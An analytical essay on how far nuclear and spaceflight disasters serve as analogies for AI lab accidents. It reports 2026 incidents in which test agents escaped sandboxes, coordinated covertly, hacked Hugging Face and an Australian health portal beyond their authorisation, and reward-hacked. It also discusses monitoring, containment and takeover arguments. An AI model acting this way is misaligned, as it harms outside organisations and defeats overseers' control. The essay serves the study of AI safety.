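# Limits of the nuclear and spaceflight disaster analogy for AI lab accidents

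## The three disasters and what people infer from them about AI

Three disasters are the standard comparisons for an accident at a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI): the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and the destruction of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, three months later. An AI lab accident is unintended harm that an AI system causes while its developer is training, testing or using it, or after release because of a flaw the developer missed.

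Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons and arms races are separate from the accident comparison, which depends on how machines fail, how organisations run them and how the public responds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. Much of that writing concerns rivalry between states, deterrence and treaties, and its value depends on how governments behave towards one another.

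### The course of the disasters

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a fault at four in the morning on 28 March 1979. John Kemeny, the mathematician who chaired the official inquiry, called the fault "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). A relief valve, which lets off pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings partly contradicted one another, the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which Kemeny led, attributed the accident to "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" and found that deficient training had left the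 staff unprepared. It also blamed how the industry and its regulator approached safety.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its solid rocket boosters to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold stiffens rubber, and the forecast was for a freezing night. The evening before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers faulted both the joint and the way NASA had decided to launch.

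At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine that was running down could keep the cooling pumps going. Two design defects combined during the test. In the reactor's condition at the time, more steam in the core strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the reaction, also had graphite sections attached to their ends. When a fully withdrawn rod started downwards, it pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The pumps slowed, steam built up, and the operators triggered an emergency shutdown just before a surge of power destroyed the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by a safety advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. Engineers had discovered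 the rod defect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people in the industry believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

### Normal accidents and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that systems with two properties will produce such accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them. He called these normal accidents. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and the operators see the results only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) illustrates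 these properties with everyday cases. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a mostly predictable order. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve, the ambiguous panel light and the gaps in training were each survivable, and the damage came from their combination.

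In this theory, a "normal" accident is one to be expected in the long run, even if such accidents are rare. Suppose each reactor has a constant chance of one in a thousand per year of meeting a fatal combination. Among 400 reactors running for five years, the chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. Engineers may lower the yearly chance as they learn, but Perrow argued that added safeguards are also parts that create new interactions, so past a certain point extra protection makes the system harder to understand.

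Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, expected to find misconduct when she began studying Challenger. She told Columbia Magazine that the commission's report had left her with an impression of "amoral, calculating managers". Documents in the National Archives instead showed that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and followed it consistently. Its engineers could examine the O-rings only after a shuttle had come back. They found damage, applied a remedy such as heat-resistant putty, and watched the next shuttle return safely. After enough flights, NASA treated the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed from it yet. By January 1986 the burden of proof had reversed, so engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to show that it was unsafe, and they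 had too little data on cold weather to do so. The pattern recurred in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven died. The investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger.

Perrow argues that even an honest and careful organisation will have accidents when its technology is complex and tightly coupled. Vaughan instead argues that a fairly simple part can destroy a spacecraft when an organisation has grown used to the part's defects. Challenger fits Perrow's theory poorly, since engineers already distrusted the part that failed.

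Three Mile Island can support either Perrow's reading or Vaughan's. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that the plant had accumulated years of minor anomalies, which staff handled with informal workarounds that became standard practice. They offer this as a complement to Perrow's account. Chernobyl is harder to classify. Bianchi and colleagues write that it unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, and the interaction of pumps, steam and rods did surprise the operators. But the designers had known about the problem with the rods for three years. That part is closer to Vaughan's account, although "normalization" may be too orderly a word, because the IAEA group found that the designers' organisation had announced restrictions on withdrawing the rods, never imposed them, and apparently forgot the matter.

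### Three claims about AI

Barkett and colleagues defend the organisational claim that AI companies drift towards failure for the same reasons as NASA and the nuclear industry did. Their September 2026 paper adds the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 to Challenger and Three Mile Island. In all of these cases they find four mechanisms, including commercial or political pressure to deliver and the habit of treating past success as proof of safety, and they find the same mechanisms at today's leading AI companies. They hold that the danger exists "regardless of how capable AI systems become", because it comes from the institutions, and that an organisation can drift without bad actors and even while completing every safety procedure. They acknowledge that what they observe at AI companies is consistent with normalization, but also with companies learning and adapting under difficult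 conditions.

The system claim is that AI technology fails in the way reactors and rockets do, through unforeseen interactions among parts. Bianchi and colleagues made the case for it in 2023. They illustrated complexity by comparing old and new translation software. The older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check the output of each step before it reached the next. A modern neural network does the whole job in one pass, without those checkpoints. Bianchi and colleagues were more cautious about coupling. They classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected future AI to join nuclear plants in Perrow's dangerous category of complex, tightly coupled systems. Their example was a self-driving car with a language model that has access to the brakes and the steering. They suggested that asking a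 person to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling.

They also extended Perrow's scheme with two features that reactors lack. AI models are easy to obtain, so the possible points of failure are spread all over the world. The models are also incomplete, meaning that they work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often do worse in unfamiliar conditions. The authors ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80 per cent of the time. Their own cases are mild by comparison. In one, children ordered toys through a voice assistant with access to their parents' credit card. This illustrates coupling well but complexity poorly, since anybody could have foreseen it. The authors also assure readers that AI poses no fatal risks "any time soon". The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked or tampered with outside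 computer systems, have dated that assurance and made the prediction of tighter coupling look more accurate.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known proponent of the public reaction claim, that one visible AI disaster would change public opinion and regulation as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian* in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton meant an AI-powered attack on electricity generation that causes a huge brownout and takes down the financial system or the power grid for an extended period. Hinton thinks the world could recover from it and that the shock would make political leaders "sit up and take notice", though he said only that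 the event "may be enough" to make people pay attention.

Hinton thus uses Chernobyl to illustrate consequences, and its causes, defective design and poor management, play no part in his scenario. The attack might come from AI systems acting on their own or from people directing them, and in the second case it would not be an accident. He also distinguishes this event from his larger fear, which is extinction. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that when Channel 4 News asked Hinton later that month whether AI might exterminate mankind, he saw "a significant chance of that". The headline applies the name Chernobyl to a conversation about extinction, but the event Hinton described to the *Guardian* is one that people survive and respond to.

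Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, draws his analogy from a different disaster, the 1937 burning of the airship Hindenburg, which "destroyed global interest in airships", as quoted in Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. He expects commercial haste to produce the AI equivalent, perhaps a lethal software update for driverless cars or an AI-driven breach of airline systems, according to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026). Hinton hopes that a disaster would alert governments to the danger, while Wooldridge warns that it could permanently end public trust in the technology.

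### What an argument by analogy needs

In an argument by analogy, we infer that a new case will turn out like a known one because the two share some features. The inference is only as good as the link between those features and the outcome. Challenger and an AI company's latest model are both American, expensive and famous, but these similarities give us no reason to expect an AI accident, because none of them made the shuttle break apart. If managers in both cases treated each past success as evidence that the next attempt would be safe, we may be able to infer a good deal about the risk of an AI accident.

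The same test applies to objections. Most differences between a reactor and a language model are irrelevant, because a difference weakens a claim only if the claim depends on the feature that differs. The three claims depend on different features, so a difference that weakens one may not affect the others.

| Claim | What AI must share with the old cases | A difference that would damage the claim | A difference that leaves it intact |
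|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Managers under pressure to deliver, who take past success as proof of safety | Safety staff who can stop a release whatever the schedule | AI systems have no fuel, valves or seals |
| System | Parts that interact in unforeseen ways, with little time to step in | Harm that follows from what the system pursues while every part works as designed | AI companies are younger than NASA was in 1986 |
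| Public reaction | A sudden, visible event that people readily blame on the technology | Damage that builds up over years and in many places | The harm comes from a power cut instead of radiation |

A reader can therefore accept one claim and reject another. Believing that AI systems fail in an entirely new way, for example, is not by itself a reason to doubt that their makers cut corners as NASA did.

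Hatz defends the nuclear comparison in AI governance against critics who find the two fields too different, arguing that researchers often use it for purposes that do not require close similarity. They use it to borrow concepts, to warn about policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences can also be informative, such as when a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This defence covers borrowing Perrow's vocabulary to ask better questions about an AI system, but not predicting that AI companies will drift into disaster or that a blackout will change governments' minds, because such predictions are justified only if the causes match.

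Even official inquiries have difficulty determining which features caused an outcome. In 1986, the IAEA's advisory group relied on Soviet experts, who attributed Chernobyl largely to operators breaking rules. The group's 1992 revision shifted the emphasis to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems, according to the IAEA's summary. The group had listed sustained running at very low power as forbidden in 1986, but it turned out that no rule had prohibited it. Anyone applying the lesson of Chernobyl to another industry in 1987 would have recommended stricter discipline for operators. The group also listed other weaknesses, such as a failure of the pumps or of a fuel channel, that could have set off the same or an almost identical accident, and asked whether it mattered which one had done so. It may not matter much for the safety of that reactor, but it matters for an analogy,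 because a case with several sufficient causes cannot show which of them a new technology must share for the analogy to hold.

The choice of cases raises a further difficulty, mostly for the organisational claim. Barkett and colleagues chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. That finding makes it more plausible that AI companies have these dynamics too, but it also weakens the forecast. Most organisations in those industries have never had a disaster like Challenger, and pressure and overconfidence alone cannot explain why some do.

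## Whether a system that pursues goals fails like a machine

The system claim treats an AI system as a machine whose parts break or interact badly. The agency objection is that this leaves out what AI agents do. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions on a computer, choosing each one based on the result of the last.

A reactor or a rubber seal has no aim, but an AI agent looks for ways to finish its task because its developer trained it by rewarding success. The agent may treat a safeguard like any other obstacle and try different ways around it until one works. Safety methods that assume random failure therefore understate the risk, since an agent's search leads it to weak points that a random fault would rarely hit.

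The argument does not require an AI to be conscious or malicious. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how training would lead an AI to "want" to succeed at its current task, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and gain capabilities that help with tasks in general. An OpenAI employee described the practical difficulty in Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026): "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do."

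### An illustration with two barriers

Probabilistic risk assessment, a standard method in the nuclear industry, uses the failure rates of parts and the ways their failures combine to calculate how likely an accident is. For example, suppose two barriers each fail 1 time in 100, and harm follows only if both fail. If the failures are independent, we can multiply the rates, so both barriers fail 1 time in 10,000.

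Backups often fail together, however. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had a primary O-ring and a backup, and the same cold night stiffened both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The beta-factor model allows for this in a simple way. For two barriers, it assumes that a share β of each barrier's failures comes from a cause that also defeats the other. If one barrier fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 1 per cent and β at 10 per cent, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause.

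Now suppose an agent is trying to get through. It passes the first barrier 1 time in 100, as before, but what it learned or obtained there may help it pass the second. If it then passes the second barrier half the time, it gets through both 1 time in 200, which is 50 times the rate for independent barriers.

| Assumption | Both barriers fail in one run | At least one such failure in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
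| The barriers fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 10% of failures have a common cause | About 1 in 925 | 66% |
| An agent that passes the first barrier passes the second half the time | 1 in 200 | 99% |

The last column assumes that every run starts afresh. If agents can pass their discoveries on to later runs, one success makes the next more likely, so the failure rate changes from run to run.

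### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Agents passed on their discoveries in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

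OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. On 8 July they reached the internet through the package service, which they also used to leave messages for one another. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

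Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, suspicious activity on OpenAI's internal network set off an alarm. OpenAI's investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and the company made its role public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

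OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. It also found that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on the company's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Some of these agents had found the right answer days earlier but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check their method.

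The days before the attack are better evidence for the agency objection than the attack itself. Agents in earlier runs had abused the package service, and by 4 July their activity had knocked it out. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way onto the internet, which is unlike a mechanical failure because a repaired seal can fail again but does not search for another gap.

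OpenAI's technical report describes a combination of unexpected coordination, unknown software flaws and indirect network paths, which is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. But the agents at OpenAI looked for weaknesses and combined them, whereas the stuck valve and the misleading light at Three Mile Island coincided by chance.

### The breach of an Australian health portal

The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. That cannot explain a breach in Australia a few weeks earlier. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI gave an internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from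 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

In a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The company found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. It explained that the model had difficulty finding the information and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". This model, too, lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

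Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message the following afternoon. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it contradicted this in a statement later that month. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September.

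ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports Albanese's statement that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the Australian breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". The two descriptions are compatible. If the portal was easy to break into, the agent needed little skill, only a tendency to keep trying after a refusal. Ordinary security flaws are common, so this tendency matters even in models that are not exceptional hackers.

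### The reply that this was an ordinary containment failure

Many security specialists saw nothing new in the Hugging Face incident. The law professor Kate Klonick makes their case most fully in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm. She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research told reporters that anyone who says their model escaped the sandbox is admitting they built the sandbox wrong. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that critics make the same point about break-ins by other companies' models.

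Klonick also objects to how OpenAI told the story. In her view, describing the models as so capable that they fought their way out is both an apology and an advertisement, and she fears that it will lead to the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick thinks the bill addresses the risk of an overpowering machine but neglects careless testing. She would rather have mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to outsiders and security standards for internal tests. She argues that these measures make sense if AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners".

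She wrote in July, and OpenAI's August account supports much of what she says. The company had software that monitors the reasoning its models write down as they work, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a separate experiment, a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and software used with the public ChatGPT. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited systems for nuclear plants and once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because it was connected to the package service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

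Other evidence fits Klonick's account less well. She writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but they used previously unknown flaws, and they got out again a day after testing resumed. An open door also explains how the models got out but not why they tried to, and a pump would not try to leave an unlocked room. Klonick gives good reason to think that ordinary safeguards would have prevented this attack, and her description of a company cutting corners supports the organisational claim. Her reply therefore narrows the agency objection but does not answer it.

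The journalist Eoin Higgins goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). He denies that the agents were "hacking" at all and holds that they followed a logical path that OpenAI had failed to close. But the agents described their actions as unauthorised and continued, which is hard to reconcile with his account. His stronger point is that METR, a nonprofit that investigated the models' behaviour, did not assess the safeguards. The estimates of how well they would have worked are OpenAI's own.

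The estimate for the monitoring software has a further problem, because OpenAI obtained it by replaying finished runs. Replaying the readings from a broken pump is enough to test whether a disconnected alarm would have sounded, since the pump would have broken in the same way with the alarm connected. But an agent that came up against a working monitor might have stopped, or it might have looked for a way around that too. The replay shows that the software can recognise this behaviour, but not what the agents would have done next.

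### What nuclear engineers already allow for

Another reply is that competent engineers long ago gave up the method the objection attacks, which is simply to multiply failure rates. The mathematics of risk assessment can represent an agent. For example, the beta-factor model reproduces the result for the agent in the illustration, with both barriers failing 1 time in 200, if β is set just under 50 per cent.

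β is hard to choose for AI models. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from records of how often similar pumps have failed together, because next year's pumps will be much like this year's. AI models change far more from one generation to the next. A value measured on an older model could be badly wrong for a newer one that finds flaws its predecessor missed, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Risk assessment need not understate the danger from an agent, but it probably will if its numbers come from past failures.

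Nuclear engineers also plan for saboteurs. American regulators specify the kind of attack that a plant must withstand, and inspectors stage mock assaults to test the guards. Planners assume that an intruder will look for the weakest point and may have help from inside, rather than estimating how often a fence fails at random. This answers the objection's complaint about method, because it gives AI companies a way to design safeguards against something that searches for gaps. But it also accepts the objection's main premise. If we have to treat an AI system as a possible intruder, we are borrowing from the nuclear industry's security practice, and we can learn little about such a system from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

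OpenAI's technical report takes this approach, recommending several overlapping and independent controls and assuming that models may attack them. Independence is harder to achieve here than with equipment. Two pumps are largely independent if they have separate power supplies and different designs, but two barriers are independent against an agent only if whatever gets it past one doesn't help it past the other. Even partial independence is worthwhile. If better design cut the agent's chance of passing the second barrier in the illustration, once past the first, from one half to one tenth, both would fail 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200.

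An AI agent also differs from a saboteur in ways that make it easier to guard against in some respects and harder in others. The Hugging Face agents broke in to get test answers. Some stopped when they judged the attack to be wrong, and the hundredfold drop in OpenAI's experiment suggests that a developer can do a great deal to change how agents behave. A nuclear plant's operator has no such influence over terrorists. But a plant tries to keep intruders out, while an AI company has to run its agents inside its own systems, many times over, and give them tools.

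### People with goals in the old accidents

The old disasters also involved goals, because people ran the machines. Before the test at Chernobyl, the operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have occurred when the turbine stopped, apparently so that they could repeat the test if the first attempt failed. They treated a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing their task, which is the behavior the agency objection describes. On this view, critics should compare an AI agent with a reactor and its staff, rather than with a reactor alone.

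This correction is fair, and it supports the organisational claim, which was about people. It also means that safety engineers have long experience of clever workarounds. It gives less support to the system claim, because the goals at Chernobyl were the operators', and the reactor was a physical process. Better training or stricter supervision could change what the operators did, and the reactor would not respond by finding a new way to defeat its protections. The operators also had good reason to want the reactor intact, since they were inside the building. An agent in a test has no comparable stake in the safety of an outside company. It can also work much faster than people can follow. Klonick notes that Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions.

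### Leveson's systems approach

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an approach to safety in which an accident can happen even when every part of a system meets its specification. The parts include managers, operators and the incentives they work under. She treats safety as an emergent property, which means that it depends on how the parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting them one at a time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on her approach to argue that AI developers should learn from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger.

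An analyst using this approach starts with the losses to be prevented and works back to hazards, the system conditions that could lead to those losses. The best remedy is to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. If that isn't possible, the analyst adds controls that return the system to a safe condition. Kroll and colleagues contrast this with the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities and then ignoring the result, which they say gives a false sense of control.

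The approach fits the events at OpenAI well. In May, agents turned the package service into a message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them for downloading software. They exploited no flaw, and every part worked as designed. An analyst could also have identified the hazard behind the July attack without knowing about the hidden flaws or estimating their probability, just by seeing that a sandbox that should have had no internet access was connected to a service that did. OpenAI could then have removed or closely monitored the connection, whether the danger came from a random fault, a careless employee or an agent looking for test answers.

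Of all the replies, this one best answers the objection's conclusion about safety methods, because it offers an established method that does not rely on random failure. Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is so new that safety has to be "reinvented from scratch". They are right about the method, but AI is harder to handle than they suggest. They cite Leveson's warning that designers may assume a narrower range of behaviour than the real system is capable of. Careful study can gradually close that gap for a reactor, but with AI agents, each more capable model can reopen it by finding routes that the designers had not considered.

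Removing a hazard avoids this problem, because an agent with no connection to the internet cannot find a way to use it. But many agents are useful only because they are connected. OpenAI had asked the model in the Australian case to find published statistics online, so its task required the same kind of access that it misused. To be safe, the system needed a control that could distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones, and that would still hold when the model did not get the answer it was looking for.

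## Whether AI accidents are single events that an industry can learn from

An industry can still learn from a failure of its safeguards. The nuclear and space industries learned from disasters that each happened at an identifiable time and place. Investigators established causes and recommended changes, and NASA and the nuclear operators survived to make them. AI companies can do the same only if somebody notices the harm and people can still correct the system afterwards.

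### Harm without an event

Diffuse harm is damage spread over many people, places or years, with no single moment at which it happens. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how such harm could end in catastrophe. In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, which will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his approach to how NASA models risk, by looking for plausible mission failures without proving that any will occur.

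The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and repeated attacks can use up money and staff, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many of the effects, so they have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. These harms could also make it harder to learn from them, because an inquiry needs powerful people who want one and a public that will believe its findings.

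The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Investigators might then study the final shock and overlook the years of damage that made it fatal. An investigation might not even begin, because systemic harm, as Bales describes it, has no "single, acute event" behind it and no single agent responsible. A government would have no obvious time to appoint a commission and no one company whose records it could demand.

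But much of Chernobyl's harm was diffuse too. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the long-term toll is a disputed statistical estimate. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, put it at up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people. In 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues estimated that the accident would cause about 25,000 cancers other than thyroid cancer across Europe by 2065, with a range of 11,000 to 59,000. They thought national cancer statistics would probably never show the increase. Doctors cannot tell which of these cancers the accident caused, but the reactor explosion still led to an inquiry.

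An inquiry depends more on a visible cause than on visible victims. Some AI accidents have had a visible cause, including the Hugging Face break-in, which investigators could date almost to the hour. Many of the harms Bales describes are not AI lab accidents. If a company replaces its clerks with AI that does their work well, the clerks may suffer, but nothing has malfunctioned. Bales's model mainly shows that the disaster analogy leaves out much of what could go wrong with AI.

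The analogy is harder to apply to a flawed release that gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice. The harm would be spread across many people, like the cancers from Chernobyl, but there would be no explosion to draw attention to it. Each user would see only a few answers, so only someone comparing a great many conversations could find the pattern.

### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A flaw in one copy is therefore in all of them. Suppose a fault appears once in a million tasks. If people give the model 100 million tasks a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day. A developer who tries 10,000 tasks before release has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need to try about three million for a 95 per cent chance.

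Such repetition can help investigators, who would have more cases in a week than the nuclear industry has had meltdowns in its history. But it helps only if someone recognises the cases. The daily average may also be misleading. If the fault depends on something many copies encounter at once, such as a change to a popular website, a month's worth of failures could happen in an afternoon.

The 2026 disclosures show how long such cases can go unrecognised. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a wider review of what its agents had done. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026; TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The review involves roughly 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI has warned that it could take months (IANS, *OpenAI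 alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company would not say whether the images showed real people (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, 2026).

An organization could be notified without having been hacked. ABC News reports that OpenAI's agents read public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's and Census Bureau's websites in unexpected ways, and that the company found no sign of a compromise. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The break-in at Hugging Face remains the most severe case OpenAI has found.

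Other companies' models also broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed one such case. Google confirmed, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. The startup Irregular ran the tests for both Google and Meta, and its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. This resembles a common-cause failure, but one that affected several companies. Models with different weights reached outside systems because of the same contractor's mistake, so counting each company's disclosure as separate evidence about its model would overstate what we know.

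Older technologies also had shared flaws. Engineers in Lithuania were able to find the control rod defect three years before the Chernobyl accident because the Soviet Union had built a series of reactors with the same rods. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor caused both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. In both industries the flaw outlasted the first warning, but engineers eventually corrected it across the fleet. Recurrence in AI therefore differs from these cases in scale and speed, which does little to weaken the organisational claim.

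A developer can correct some AI models much faster than anyone could refit a reactor. If users reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can replace it for everyone at once, although a new mistake can spread just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun flattering users excessively.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. Aviation authorities were able to ground the 737 MAX worldwide because they knew which airlines used it and could stop it from taking off. A developer may not know who is running copies of its model, and some users may prefer the flawed version, particularly if the flaw is a missing safeguard.

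### The first critical try

Developers can correct even a hosted model only while they control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system would end that control for good. He writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must succeed at alignment, which means making an AI reliably act as its makers intend, on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned.

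Yudkowsky argues that developers can experiment safely only on weaker systems, so whatever they learn there has to carry over to a system that is dangerous if they are wrong. But greater intelligence gives a system new options, so some problems will first appear at the dangerous level, and others may return after an early fix seemed to remove them. For example, a system can behave well in order to deceive its programmers only once it understands that they are watching. If such a problem first appears in a system that can kill everyone, nobody survives to apply the lesson. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

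*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents the problem as a gap between "before", when an AI cannot yet overpower humanity, and "after", and uses space probes and nuclear reactors as comparisons. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) develops the comparison with probes through the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked during the 11-month flight, propellant vapours collected in the fuel lines, and the engine exploded when it restarted. NASA had test chambers, experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics, but its ground tests did not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

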